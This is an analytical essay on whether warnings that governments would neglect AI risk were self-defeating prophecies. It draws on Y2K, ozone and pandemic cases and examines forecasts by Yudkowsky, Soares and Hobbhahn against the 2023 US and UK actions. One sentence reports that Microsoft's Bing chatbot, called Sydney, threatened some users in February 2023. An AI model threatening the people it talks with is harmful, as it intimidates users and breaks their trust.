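# Were warnings that governments would neglect AI risk self-defeating prophecies?

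## What is a self-defeating prophecy, and how can one be recognised?

A self-defeating prophecy is a forecast that makes its own outcome less likely because people hear it and act on it. If a radio presenter predicts gridlock for a holiday weekend, enough drivers may stay at home to keep the roads clear. The presenter then looks foolish, even though the forecast was useful. A self-fulfilling prophecy is a forecast that becomes more likely to come true because people act on it.

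For years, people who feared that artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe also said that governments would ignore the danger or act too late. In 2023, the United States and Britain acted sooner than many of those people had expected. The pessimists, who put a high probability on catastrophe and expected institutions to respond badly, may have just misjudged governments. Or their forecasts may have helped to produce the response, in which case their error is partly a sign that the forecasts did some good. It is also unclear whether the optimists were right. They expected society to notice and manage AI's risks through ordinary adaptation, but some of that adaptation may have come from the alarm they discounted.

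People on both sides often conflate two claims. A danger warning is a claim that AI could cause catastrophe. A forecast of neglect is a claim that governments or society will fail to respond seriously. Someone can believe either claim without the other. An engineer may think AI is dangerous but trust regulators to cope, while a cynic may expect regulators to do nothing about a danger he thinks is imaginary. Government action is evidence against the forecast of neglect, but it is not evidence for or against the danger warning.

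### Jonah, Marx and the bank run

The English logician John Venn wrote in the nineteenth century of "suicidal prophecies", which he found in insurance. Suppose an insurer's tables show that moving to Madeira harms most English people but helps most people with tuberculosis. Once applicants have read the tables, English people with tuberculosis will describe themselves in whichever way gets them the better rate, and the tables will no longer be accurate.

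Venn, in *Statistics as Applied to Human Action*, contrasted predictions about people with astronomy. Printing an almanac doesn't affect the planets, but publishing a prediction about people gives them a new motive. His example was the prophet Jonah, who announces that Nineveh will fall. The people repent and the city survives. Had Jonah also foretold the repentance, they might never have repented. He could have protected himself by saying that the city would fall if the people did not repent, since only the unconditional prediction risked falsifying itself. Venn also saw that publication causes the problem. Jonah could have foreseen the effect of his announcement, privately told a friend what would happen, and been right. Venn thought a public forecaster could not avoid the problem, but a forecast stated as a probability can often use a number that stays accurate after publication.

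The American sociologist Robert Merton took the phrase from Venn in a 1936 paper on the unanticipated consequences of deliberate action. His example was Karl Marx's prediction that wealth would become more concentrated and workers more miserable. Socialists spread the prediction, workers organised partly because of it, and their unions then slowed the process Marx had described.

Twelve years later, in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, Merton (1948) turned to the opposite case and gave it the name still used today. His example was an invented bank in 1932. The bank is solvent, but a rumour spreads that it is not. Depositors queue to withdraw their money, the queue alarms more depositors, and within two days the bank has failed. Whoever started the rumour can then cite the failure as proof. Merton defined the suicidal prophecy only in a footnote, as one that changes people's behaviour so much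 that it fails to come true.

Self-defeating prophecies have been studied less than self-fulfilling ones. In *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, a survey of the research, the sociologist Michael Biggs (2011) remarked that the self-defeating kind had attracted little attention, then left it out for lack of space. His account of the self-fulfilling kind is still the best place to start, because he defines it strictly. In his example, a teacher believes that a pupil is gifted and therefore teaches that pupil better, which makes the pupil do well. Biggs also requires a counterfactual, meaning an account of what would have happened without some cause. If the pupil would have done just as well had the teacher thought them mediocre, the teacher had merely recognised a gifted child.

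Turned round, his scheme gives three conditions for a self-defeating prophecy:

1. Someone made the forecast.
2. People acted because of it.
3. The outcome would otherwise have occurred.

Any one of these conditions can fail even when the other two appear to be met. People may misremember "this could happen" as "this will happen", and so credit or blame a forecaster for a prediction he never made. People who act around the time of a forecast may do so for unrelated reasons. And the outcome might not have happened even if nobody had acted, in which case the forecast was a false alarm.

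Merton's footnote covers only prophecies that fail, but a forecast can make its outcome less likely without preventing it. This report therefore reads "would otherwise have occurred" as "would otherwise have been more likely". If pessimistic forecasts cut the chance of government neglect from 90% to 60%, they were self-defeating in this sense, even though neglect was still the likelier result.

Biggs adds that the people involved misread what happened. In a self-fulfilling prophecy, a teacher whose high expectations helped a pupil succeed thinks the pupil was brilliant from the start. After a self-defeating prophecy, people are likely to conclude that there was never anything to worry about, since nothing happened.

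### Predictions and warnings

In *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* (2016), the philosopher Stefan Schubert argued that forecasters underestimate how hard others will work to avert a disaster. He called this error sleepwalk bias, because they picture humanity sleepwalking into the disaster. His examples include predictions that resources would run out, the Year 2000 computer bug, and Marx's expectation that the ruling classes would do nothing to head off revolution.

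He offered two explanations. The first is that it is easy to extend a trend but hard to work out how millions of people will respond to it. The second is that people confuse predictions with warnings. A prediction is what the speaker would bet on, all things considered, while a warning, in Schubert's sense, is a conditional forecast of what will happen unless somebody acts. Venn had drawn much the same distinction between categorical and hypothetical statements. Schubert argues that people turn reasonable warnings into overly gloomy predictions without noticing. The economist Thomas Malthus may have had a conditional forecast mistaken for a prediction. He is mocked for predicting that the world would run out of food, but one commenter on Schubert's essay objected that Malthus had said this would happen if population grew without limit, which it did not.

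The essay also defends the gloomier, flat prediction. Suppose an expert tells a minister that disaster will come if nobody does anything. The minister can relax, knowing that somebody always does something. The minister will be much less comfortable if the expert says that disaster will probably come even allowing for everything that people are likely to do. The flat prediction may therefore move people more than the conditional one, and Schubert suggested that this might even be why people make flat predictions.

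His argument is clever, but he had no data for it, and the approach could go wrong. An official who hears that disaster is likely whatever anyone does might conclude that effort is pointless. A forecaster who makes flat predictions also loses credibility each time the disaster doesn't happen. And if forecasters know that flat predictions work better, they may start stating higher probabilities in public than they believe, and then nobody can tell a sincere forecast from a tactical one. Still, the mechanism is plausible enough that we can't simply attribute a failed forecast of neglect to bad judgement.

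Readers of the essay objected that people have sleepwalked into disasters. Diplomats had more than a month to stop the First World War, and the crew of the Titanic had over two and a half hours to fill the lifeboats. Schubert answered that he had never denied this; he claimed only that people expect it more often than it happens. Another commenter pointed out that testing this claim would take a representative sample of past predictions, with a record of how each turned out, rather than anecdotes. Schubert had no such sample, so sleepwalk bias remains a reasonable hunch.

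He later added that sleepwalking is more likely when the catastrophe arrives too fast, when it is hard to see coming, when voters have more pressing concerns, when rival parties each wait for the others to pay, or when the problem turns out to be technically harder than it looked. He named artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can do, as a possible case of a danger that is hard to see coming, so by his account a forecast that AI risk will be neglected deserves more respect than most forecasts of neglect. He also warned against taking comfort from the argument, because optimistic predictions can defeat themselves too, since fewer people deal with a problem if everyone hears that others will.

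### Four tests of causation

Psychologists can study self-fulfilling beliefs with experiments. In one design that Biggs describes, doctors give two groups of patients the same painkiller through a drip but tell only one group. The difference in pain between the groups is due to belief. Researchers can't randomly assign gloomy forecasts to governments to see whether the forecasts change what happens. Economic historians use a rougher method for bank failures. They check whether a bank's finances and the wider economy predicted its collapse, and suspect panic if they did not. Researchers can do something similar for governments by estimating how much of a response other causes leave unexplained, and four tests help with this.

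Timing is the easiest test to apply. If a response began before anyone in government had encountered the forecast, the forecast cannot have caused it. If the response came a week after some other shock, the shock may have been the larger cause. Timing is better for ruling causes out than for confirming them, because many events precede any given law.

Comparing countries can help show whether a prophecy defeated itself. If countries where warnings were loud acted and similar countries without such warnings did not, the warnings probably prompted the action. If countries that ignored the warnings came to no harm, the harm was probably not coming. When the forecast is of neglect, the harm is the neglect itself, so the test is whether a government that heard little from the pessimists ignored AI risk or acted anyway.

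Government responses may also contain traces of the warners' ideas, such as a phrase, a numerical threshold or a reporting duty that the warners had proposed and hardly anyone else had. These traces are good evidence about who shaped a response, but much weaker evidence that there would have been no response without the warnings, because a government that has already decided to act will borrow ideas from whoever has some ready.

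The last test is whether the government's response continues after the people who gave the warning lose their access to government. If it collapses, it probably depended on them. If it survives, the result is harder to interpret, because other forces may have sustained the policy all along, or the warners may have built something that can continue without them.

### The Year 2000 bug

Early programmers saved scarce memory by storing years as two digits, so a computer reading "00" might take the year 2000 for 1900. By the late 1990s many experts expected failures to cascade through payrolls, power supplies and aircraft on 1 January 2000. In February 1998 President Clinton set up a council to deal with the bug, known as Y2K. John Koskinen, who ran the effort, described the danger in conditional terms, saying just after the date had passed that the world as people knew it would have ended if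 they had done no further work on the problem in the previous two years.

The US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, in *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), estimated American spending on the Y2K problem at $100 billion and cited a journalist's figure of $500 billion for the world. When the date came, a few things broke, but without serious consequences. Some credit card companies billed customers twice, Medicare paid some claims late, and a spy satellite system worked less well for a while. Quiggin, an Australian economist who had been a sceptic at the time, wrote in a later blog post, *Y2K*, that everyone then claimed victory, including a few believers in the apocalypse who suggested that the authorities were hiding it.

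Both the timing and the traces indicate that people acted on Y2K because of the forecast. Organisations would not have spent such sums on date fields unprompted, and they spent them on the checking and rewriting that the warners had asked for. It is unclear whether the collapse would have happened without that work, and comparing countries gives some reason to doubt it. Quiggin (2005), in *The Y2K scare*, pointed to Italy, where the official Y2K body first met in February 1999 and its head estimated, with months to go, that only 15% of Italians knew what the bug was. Eastern Europe did almost nothing. A British task force advised travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around the new year, and the American and Australian governments planned to withdraw embassy staff. Italy was fine. Schools and small businesses that had made no repairs reopened in January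 with few problems or none.

The Senate committee admitted that this had surprised it, and gave four possible reasons. Americans had known little about how far other countries depended on computers, or how ready they were. Countries that started late had done more in the last two months of 1999 than anyone realised, with the help of American tools and experience, and some had simply turned their computers' clocks back. Multinational companies had fixed their own plants abroad and pressed the host countries to do the same. Countries that had run out of time had put extra staff on standby or switched to manual operation to deal with faults quickly.

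The official explanations have some merit. Koskinen told Congress that by June 1999 nearly all of the more than 170 countries at a United Nations meeting had begun a serious national effort, so Italy is not a clear example of a country that heard no warning. But Quiggin had answers to these explanations. He thought that having fewer computers might have protected very poor countries, but not Italy, and that places relying on old machines and old code should have suffered most. He also argued that if late starters could borrow American work so easily, the job had never required checking every device individually, and Australia could have waited and borrowed too. The committee's point about standby staff seems to support him as well. If late starters managed by keeping people on hand to repair what broke, they were using the cheap approach he favoured for most systems, "fix on failure". The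 committee's own figures for embedded chips, the small processors inside lifts and industrial equipment, also shifted towards his view, with the expected failure rate falling from 2–3% in early 1999 to 0.001% by the end of the year.

The Y2K warnings changed behaviour on a vast scale and, as Quiggin grants, prevented some minor trouble, but the predicted collapse would almost certainly not have happened without them. The committee disagreed to the end and judged that the money had been necessary. The case shows that a false alarm that people act on looks, from the outside, just like a self-defeating prophecy. Quiggin noticed that this creates an incentive to call for comprehensive repairs, because people who did so could credit the repairs if nothing went wrong and ran little risk of looking wrong themselves. Anyone who says that a warning about AI averted something can make the same argument,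 so they should have to show more than that the predicted outcome didn't happen.

Y2K also shows that a forecast of neglect can be right even when the warning of danger is wrong. American and British officials said that Italy would neglect the bug and would suffer. Italy did neglect it by their standards, but it didn't suffer.

### The ozone layer

The warning about the ozone layer is the standard example of one that worked. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. In 1987 governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which limited CFCs and was later amended to phase them out.

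All countries share the ozone layer, so no country can show what would have happened without the treaty. Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009), in *What would have happened to the ozone layer*, instead used a computer model to simulate a world where emissions of CFCs and similar chemicals grew by 3% a year with no regulation. By 2020 the simulated world had lost 17% of its ozone relative to 1980, and by 2065 it had lost 67%. The Antarctic ozone hole lasted all year, and a similar hole formed over the Arctic. People in a city at the latitude of Washington would have burned after about five minutes in the sun. This answer is about as firm as a counterfactual gets because it rests mostly on atmospheric chemistry, whereas the argument about what would otherwise have happened with Y2K was never fully settled.

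Its firm conclusion, though, is about a world where nobody regulates CFCs at all, which differs from a world where Molina and Rowland never publish. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, when the case against them was still mostly theoretical, and the warning does seem to have caused that ban. The treaty came later, two years after British scientists reported the hole over Antarctica, and a hole that size would have frightened people even if nobody had predicted it. Without the earlier theory, scientists would have needed longer to find the cause. So the 1974 warning may have brought regulation forward by years rather than saved the whole ozone layer. Those years mattered a good deal because emissions were growing. But saying that a warning hastened action is a smaller claim than saying that nobody would have acted without it, and the same choice between the two claims comes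 up with AI.

The ozone case does well on the other tests. The treaty's list of controlled substances opens with the chemicals that Molina and Rowland had warned about. The response has also outlasted the people who prompted it. Rowland died in 2012 and Molina in 2020, and between those years governments extended the treaty to another family of gases. The United Nations weather agency, WMO (2026), ranked the 2025 ozone hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. The mass of missing ozone peaked at 36.7 million tons, against an average of 50.1 million for 1990–2010. These figures vary with the weather from year to year, so one mild season is weak evidence by itself, but it fits the longer recovery.

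Richard Stolarski, one of the paper's co-authors, told NASA Earth Observatory that he had not expected the Montreal Protocol to work as well as it has, and put this down to his own naivety about politics. His doubt was a mild forecast of a weak political response, and it turned out wrong. There is no sign that it made any diplomat try harder. Governments acted because of the warning about the danger, along with the ozone hole. A forecast of neglect can thus prove wrong when a warning about the danger succeeds, without having contributed to that success. Anyone who wants to credit the AI pessimists has to rule out this possibility.

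### Warnings about pandemics

Governments sometimes neglect a risk even when prominent, well-connected people warn them about it. In 2015 Bill Gates told a large audience that the world was not ready for the next epidemic. In September 2019 the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, a panel set up by the World Health Organization and the World Bank, warned that a fast-moving respiratory disease could kill 50 to 80 million people and that governments had not prepared. American officials also rehearsed that year for an imagined influenza pandemic that began in China, and found confusion over who was in charge. Covid-19 arrived within months. Many rich countries ran short of masks and tests, and the World Health Organization later estimated about 14.9 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021.

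The forecast existed and the neglect was real, but the forecast prompted little action. One exception was CEPI, a vaccine fund launched in 2017 after the Ebola epidemic in West Africa. It had paid for work at Oxford on a vaccine against MERS, a related coronavirus, which gave the Oxford team a head start in 2020. So the warnings may have lowered the toll a little, and under the looser definition they may even have been slightly self-defeating. But a health minister in January 2020 would still have found preparations about as poor as the warners had said.

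Schubert's list of circumstances fits this case fairly well. Voters cannot see a pandemic before it starts, and once it starts there is very little time to respond. The case also belongs beside his examples of averted disasters, because a list of only averted disasters will always make forecasters look too gloomy. Officials had read these warnings and rehearsed the scenario but still did not restock, so being heard is not enough for a warning to defeat itself.

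### What governments did in 2023

With AI, the actions that seemed to contradict the forecasts of neglect fell within little more than six months:

- 24 April 2023: the British government announced a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind chatbots, with £100 million in initial funding.
- 21 July 2023: seven American AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, including security testing of their models before release.
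- 30 October 2023: President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required developers of the most powerful models to report safety test results to the government.
- 1–2 November 2023: Britain hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration on the risks of advanced AI.

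## What did pessimists predict that governments would do about AI?

Whether the events of 2023 proved the pessimists wrong depends on what they had predicted, which is hard to establish because many of them never explicitly predicted neglect. Instead, they wrote stories about the future in which nobody in power did much. The researcher Matthew Barnett later called this habit "the assumption of an inattentive humanity". When they did write down a forecast, the wording matters, because governments can fail in more than one way.

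A pessimist could predict that governments would do nothing about a danger, act too late, or act in time but do too little. The 2023 measures contradict a forecast of no response. They can't yet refute a forecast of a late response, because nobody knew in 2023 how much time was left. A forecast of a weak response is even harder to refute, because someone who expected one would have expected measures like summits and voluntary commitments.

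### Complaints about the present

On 1 May 2014 the British newspaper *The Independent* published *Transcendence Looks at the Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, an article by the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Hawking, Russell and colleagues (2014) asked readers to imagine that an alien civilisation had sent a message saying it would arrive in a few decades. They wrote that humanity would hardly reply that it would leave the lights on, yet it was treating AI in more or less that way. They complained that "little serious research is devoted to these issues outside non-profit institutes". The four institutes they named included the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that studies how to keep very capable AI under control.

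The article belongs in any history of AI warnings, but it contains no forecast about governments. Hawking and colleagues described neglect in 2014, mostly by researchers. They mentioned public authorities only when they noted that armed forces were considering autonomous weapons and that the United Nations wanted a treaty to ban them. If governments had spent billions on AI safety the following year, the article would still have been accurate. Hawking and colleagues warned that creating AI might be the last big event in human history unless people learned how to avoid the risks.

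Three years later, in his October 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky used the alien comparison to support a forecast. He credited the comparison to Russell and extended it, arguing that people foolish enough to ignore aliens due in thirty years would also respond badly to an uncertain sign that the aliens were landing in five.

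He called this the law of continued failure. His example was a country that protects all its bank accounts with nine-digit passwords stored as plain text. He argued that the country would not fix the system after thieves exposed a hundred million passwords, because a country able to learn that lesson would never have set it up. If authorities were already talking nonsense about AI, he expected by default that "they will still be saying silly things later".

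This law turns a complaint about the present into a prediction, but it seems too strong as a general rule. A government may neglect a danger because it can't cope with it, or because no official has had to consider it yet, and in the second case prompting can help. Yudkowsky did restrict the law to institutions that fall massively short, but outsiders can't easily tell which kind of neglect they are seeing.

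### Why nobody leaves the smoky room

The fire alarm in the essay's title comes from Yudkowsky's reading of a 1968 experiment. The psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to complete questionnaires in a room that began to fill with smoke. Students who were alone responded to the smoke 75% of the time, but students sitting with two actors told to look unconcerned responded only 10% of the time. In five of eight groups of three real students, nobody reported the smoke, even when it was thick enough to make them cough.

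On Yudkowsky's account, nobody wants to look panicky about something that may be harmless, so each student tries to appear calm while glancing at the others. Each therefore sees two calm people and stays put. A fire alarm gets everyone out, even though it is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming under a door. (He couldn't recall an alarm in his own life that had turned out to be a real fire.) The alarm creates common knowledge, meaning that everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it too, so walking out is no longer embarrassing.

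Yudkowsky thought that signs of artificial general intelligence, or AGI, would always be like the smoke. Some people had expected that a computer would need near-general intelligence to become world chess champion. When IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, the main lesson was that chess was easier to automate than they had thought. The Go program AlphaGo impressed Yudkowsky more because its methods were more general, but he admitted that anyone could say Go had also just been easier to automate than expected.

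Yudkowsky also did not expect experts to give warning in time. He noted that Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before they flew. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, three years before he oversaw one. Leading AI researchers had written that they would believe AGI was near when they could see how to build it, or when their own work stopped feeling difficult. Yudkowsky thought these signs would come too late to be useful, and concluded that "there isn't going to be a fire alarm."

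He then allowed several exceptions, which make the forecast much harder to refute than "Period" suggests. Shortly before the end, the signs might become so blatant that people could respectably say AGI was ten or fifteen years off, though he expected eminent researchers to keep disputing it. He thought a general panic could happen only by coincidence, perhaps because of a Hollywood film, and would focus on fairly trivial dangers. He also granted that some future surprise might change the situation, though he couldn't see how.

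Yudkowsky also wrote very little about governments, mentioning them only once, in a list of the kinds of body that the law of continued failure covers. He was mainly addressing people who wanted to put off work on AI safety until AGI was closer. Near the end, he warned that those who waited would not act until it was "too late to help much, in the best case", and that in the average case they would do nothing until it was essentially over. These lines describe people who choose to wait, and they come straight after a reminder that one can act anyway. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) used them to advertise the essay, and without that context they read like a prophecy about everybody. One reader commented that they had been waiting for warning signs and would now stop waiting.

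That comment shows that the essay could prevent the inaction it warned about and still be right that there would be no alarm. This would happen if it persuaded enough people to act without waiting for one.

Katja Grace (2021), writing for the research group AI Impacts, accepted for the sake of argument that embarrassment makes people less cautious. But she doubted that they need an alarm to overcome it, and pointed out that even real fire alarms don't reliably empty a room. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, an alarm also rang, but the people sitting with actors stayed in the room. When a Woolworths store burned in 1979, all ten people who died were in the restaurant, where some customers had reportedly wanted to finish their meals or pay the bill before leaving. Grace suspected that alarms work mostly because they wake people, because they are unbearably loud, or because someone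 in authority has already decided that everyone must leave when they ring.

In her experience, people leave a smoky room gradually. Someone asks whether anyone else can smell something, another person sniffs and agrees, and a third gets up to look. She expected concern about AI to build up in the same way, more slowly than it should but "way more than none". Concern about the ozone layer had spread from a few scientists to a 1976 report by the US National Academy of Sciences, and then to national bans. Biologists held the Asilomar conference on the risks of recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, after a few of them raised the alarm and while others still objected. She knew of no moment in either case when everybody suddenly agreed. She didn't promise that this process would be good enough for AI, and thought it looked rather unhealthy.

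Grace's argument seems stronger, at least for governments. The students in the experiment had a few minutes among strangers, whereas governments have years and employ people to assess risks. Her point about authority also helps to explain how officials can act while experts still disagree. Writing an evacuation rule months before there is any smoke doesn't make someone look frightened. Similarly, an official can require AI companies to report safety tests without announcing that catastrophe is near.

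Her historical evidence is weaker than her reasoning. Like Schubert's examples of averted disasters, her cases are ones in which people did become cautious.

### Would a disaster change anything?

People who worry about AI call an incident a "warning shot" if it reveals the danger without being catastrophic itself. Even those who expected governments to be slow could hope that a warning shot would prompt governments to act. Nate Soares, who ran MIRI at the time, argued in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (2022) that it would not, using Covid-19 as his test case.

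In early 2021 he had advised members of effective altruism to do all they could to make governments sane about biological risks, because this was a practice run for AI. The movement directs money and careers by estimated impact, and it supplied much of the funding and staff for work on AI risk. He hoped, among other things, for a ban on gain-of-function research, in which scientists study a virus by giving it new abilities, such as spreading more easily. He thought a ban ought to be far easier than restraining AI, because governments often paid for the research themselves, hardly anyone stood to make money from it, and a pandemic had just killed millions of people. If the world couldn't manage a ban even then, he had said, "you're not going to get coordination in the much harder case of AI research". By his account the movement had made a valiant effort and achieved "approximately nothing".

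Soares considered two replies. The first was that AI might need only modest help from governments, a reply he said he didn't really understand. The second was that advisers from the movement were still young and unknown, and might get much more done once they were senior. He had some sympathy for this but doubted that sensible advisers have much real effect. He wrote that anyone who still expected governments to change their minds had to explain why the voices of reason would be so much more effective in 2041 than they had been in 2021.

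Several readers thought Soares had concluded too much from one case. One listed threats that governments had responded to strongly, including the September 11 attacks, the Y2K bug, loose Soviet nuclear weapons and asteroids. Another, who had been in Britain during the pandemic, felt that policy was easy to influence. A defender of Soares answered that AI was a harder problem than any that governments had ever solved, so matching their past successes would not be enough. In this view, relying on governments would require signs that the movement could make at least one of them perform better than any government in history.

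This defence makes the forecast clearer, but also very hard to prove false. Soares was predicting a response too weak to matter, by a standard that no government has ever met. Governments could do a great deal about AI and still fall short of that standard, so nothing that happened in 2023 shows that he was wrong. That also means his forecast wasn't self-defeating, at least not in the sense of prompting a 2023 response that proved it false.

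Another commenter offered a prediction market that put a 7% chance on some prominent event making mainstream AI researchers take the risk more seriously by 2028. The market was about researchers rather than governments, but its number and date made it easier to check.

The AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn made the most detailed forecast of neglect in *The next decades might be wild* (December 2022). In his scenario, officials pass no foundational law on AI before 2030 because they are too busy dealing with scams, hacks and lawsuits. Long-term risks rarely reach the legislative agenda because voters have other worries. AI safety also becomes part of the culture wars, so any decent bill ends up with many unrelated provisions.

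In one scenario, hackers in the 2030s steal an AI model that designs medicines and release it to the public. Somebody uses it to make a pathogen, which kills about 1,000 people after its release at an airport in Dubai. No major legislation follows, and "the news cycle moves on and after a week the incident is forgotten." Other AI failures do billions of dollars of damage but drop out of the news within days, like an oil spill or a cryptocurrency scam. The public eventually demands regulation, much as it did for banks after 2008, but governments respond with "random laws on AI safety that basically achieve nothing". It is a little hard to believe that the same public would forget a thousand deaths in a week and also demand regulation on that scale.

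Schubert, in keeping with his idea of sleepwalk bias, replied that people would be far more alarmed than this. Oil spills are familiar accidents, and one spill doesn't normally make people expect many more. In Hobbhahn's story the harm comes from a new and poorly understood technology that becomes much more powerful every year, so people would have good reason to fear what came next.

Soon afterwards, in 2023, governments began to act without any such disaster, which gave Schubert more support than he needed. But his reply doesn't answer the whole scenario, because people can remember a disaster and still get only useless laws out of it. Nobody forgot Covid-19 in a week, and Soares could still complain that governments had learned little from it.

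Hobbhahn had low confidence in the details. He wrote the story to see what the world might look like if transformative AI arrived around 2036, and thought the exercise was worthwhile even if only a tenth of the story resembled reality. In April 2023 he added a note saying that his dates were too late and that he expected much of what he had described for the 2030s to happen before 2030, but he didn't revise his political predictions.

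### What would have proved them wrong

Most of these authors made more than one kind of claim, so the table sorts claims rather than authors. Later events can't change whether a description of present neglect was true. Of the other two types, only the unconditional forecast can be a self-defeating prophecy in the strict sense, for the reason Venn gave about Jonah.

Soares was writing about what governments would do after a warning shot, but his claim also works as an unconditional forecast. If governments would neglect AI even after a bad scare, they would presumably neglect it without one.

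| Claim | Type | Response expected from governments | What would show it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawking and colleagues, 2014: few people outside non-profit institutes do serious research on AI's risks | Description of present neglect | None stated | Plenty of serious research elsewhere in 2014 |
| Hawking and colleagues, 2014: AI might be humanity's last big event unless people learn to avoid the risks | Conditional warning | None stated | Good evidence that AI was never dangerous, even without precautions |
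| Yudkowsky, 2017: those who wait for an alarm will act too late or not at all | Conditional warning | Late response or none, if they wait | People wait for a clear sign and still act in time |
| Yudkowsky, 2017: no sign before AGI will make concern socially safe | Unconditional forecast | None stated | A sign that nearly everyone accepts before AGI exists |
| Yudkowsky, 2017: authorities that fail badly now will fail again when the signs are stronger | Unconditional forecast | Too weak | The same authorities start to handle the risk competently |
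| Soares, 2022: warning shots probably won't make governments act sanely on AI | Unconditional forecast | Too weak | Governments coordinate to restrain dangerous AI research |
| Hobbhahn, 2022: no foundational law before 2030, disasters soon forgotten, later laws useless | Unconditional forecast, held with low confidence | None at first, then too weak | An effective major law before 2030, or a lasting reaction to an AI disaster |

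Nobody in the table predicted that governments would never act on AI. Hobbhahn came closest, but even he described officials who are busy with AI's smaller problems in the 2020s and pass bad laws in the 2030s. These writers mostly implied, rather than stated, that governments would ignore the danger, which is the forecast that events in 2023 most clearly refuted. They may well have believed it, since MIRI later said that the response had surprised it, but an expectation they kept to themselves couldn't have changed what their audience did.

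### Was 2023 the fire alarm?

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023, some of Yudkowsky's readers decided that he had been wrong and that the alarm had gone off. One admitted that in 2017 they would never have predicted how mainstream AI risk had become. Early writers on AI safety had often assumed that the world would go from seeming fine to losing control with no useful warning. *Preparing for a warning shot*, a later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the milder claim that this assumption "looks weaker than it used to", partly because AI's abilities have turned out to be so uneven.

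The pseudonymous essayist Gwern drew the opposite lesson from the same year. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney, threatened some of its users. Gwern thought the reaction supported Yudkowsky's view, because a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". By definition, nothing terrible happens in a warning shot, so one person can take it as a warning while another dismisses it as a minor, easily patched bug.

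A commenter quoted his remark beneath *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, a post whose argument fits the remark. The post treats ChatGPT as a warning shot, but only for people who had already worked out what a talking computer would mean. Its author had spent years doing so, and wrote that "most of the action happened beforehand in my head". If an event alarms only people who have prepared for it, it doesn't create common knowledge. The post's argument would also mean that a warning people ignore at first can still affect how they read the news years later.

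By his own strict definition, Yudkowsky was right about the lack of an alarm in 2023. There was no sign of imminent AGI that everyone accepted, and researchers went on arguing about whether AGI was close or dangerous. He was less accurate in predicting that there would never be a time before the end when people could call AGI imminent without fear of looking stupid. The Bletchley Park declaration did not say that AGI was imminent, but it made worrying about advanced AI in public much less embarrassing. Governments also acted while the experts still disagreed, as one would expect from Grace's account. Yudkowsky seems to have overestimated how much depended on an alarm.

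His gloomier conclusion could still come true in another way. In the same discussion among his readers, someone suggested that the concern might last about a year, and that dangerous systems might arrive two to four years after the discussion. By then people would dismiss the subject as a stale worry from 2023, just as public concern about Covid-19 had fallen faster than the danger. Someone replied that people would probably grow more worried as companies released more powerful systems.

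If concern did fade like that, an early response would be as useless as a late one. On that timetable, the prediction would be tested between about 2025 and 2027, so the burst of activity in 2023 can't show whether it was right. President Trump's revocation of Executive Order 14110 in January 2025 shows that a government's response can end quickly, but it doesn't show that the public had become less worried.

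## How could a forecast of neglect have changed what governments did?

A forecast can affect a government only if somebody hears it and acts differently as a result. Someone who hears that governments will neglect AI risk might fund the missing work or make a career of it. A voter or a minister might be alarmed and press for action. But someone who had been thinking of lobbying might decide there is no point, which would make the forecast self-fulfilling. Funders, campaigners and pessimists all explained their decisions in writing, and judging by those explanations, the pessimists deserve less credit than one might expect.

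### Neglect as a reason to give money

Effective altruists usually compare causes by asking how important, tractable and neglected each one is. A cause is neglected if few people and little money already go towards it. Neglectedness matters because of diminishing returns. If every doubling of a problem's budget buys the same amount of progress, an extra $1 million achieves as much on a problem with a $1 million budget as an extra $100 million does on a similar problem with a $100 million budget. Donors who believe this will look for problems that other donors have missed, so telling them that hardly anyone works on AI risk is a good way to raise money for it.

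The most important donor to hear this was Open Philanthropy, a foundation that later funded much of the AI risk policy network and changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025. In May 2016, Holden Karnofsky's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* explained why the foundation would put more senior staff time into AI that year than into any other cause. He saw at least a 10% chance that within 20 years AI would change the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution had, and he considered the cause "highly neglected, particularly by philanthropists".

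Karnofsky based his case for neglect on a survey of existing work and funding. Companies and universities spent heavily on AI research, but little of that research dealt with risk. A few organisations did study the risks, but most were connected to effective altruism and they had little contact with mainstream AI researchers. Elon Musk had paid for most of a three-year programme of safety grants, but his attention had moved to OpenAI, then a non-profit. Karnofsky knew of no other private funder on that scale. The foundation had also talked to 25 AI researchers outside its own circle, most of whom had not thought much about AI risk. It found fewer firm sceptics than it had expected, although a few likely sceptics declined to talk.

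All of this describes 2016, but Karnofsky expected that by the time transformative AI was near, many people would be "intensely aware" of its benefits and risks and would work to manage them. This was one reason he thought a catastrophic accident fairly unlikely. He worried that governments would regulate too soon, not that they would do too little. He thought that regulating AI in 2016 would probably do harm, and that exaggerated media coverage had already made premature regulation a real danger. He also thought the foundation might usefully support analysts even if they simply argued against regulation for the foreseeable future.

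Karnofsky's argument needs only a modest forecast of neglect, that the gap would last for some years unless somebody paid people to fill it. It needs that much because a donor who expects others to do the work soon has no reason to pay for it. Karnofsky listed among his reservations the possibility that AI companies and researchers would cover everything and make his grants superfluous. But he also thought that fields grow slowly and that philanthropists are well placed to support them while they do, so early money could be useful even if everyone else was certain to get involved later.

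The belief that AI risk was neglected therefore attracted money, some of which later paid for people who advised governments. But it was a belief about the present, so although "few people fund this" stops being true once funders respond to it, that doesn't make it a failed prediction.

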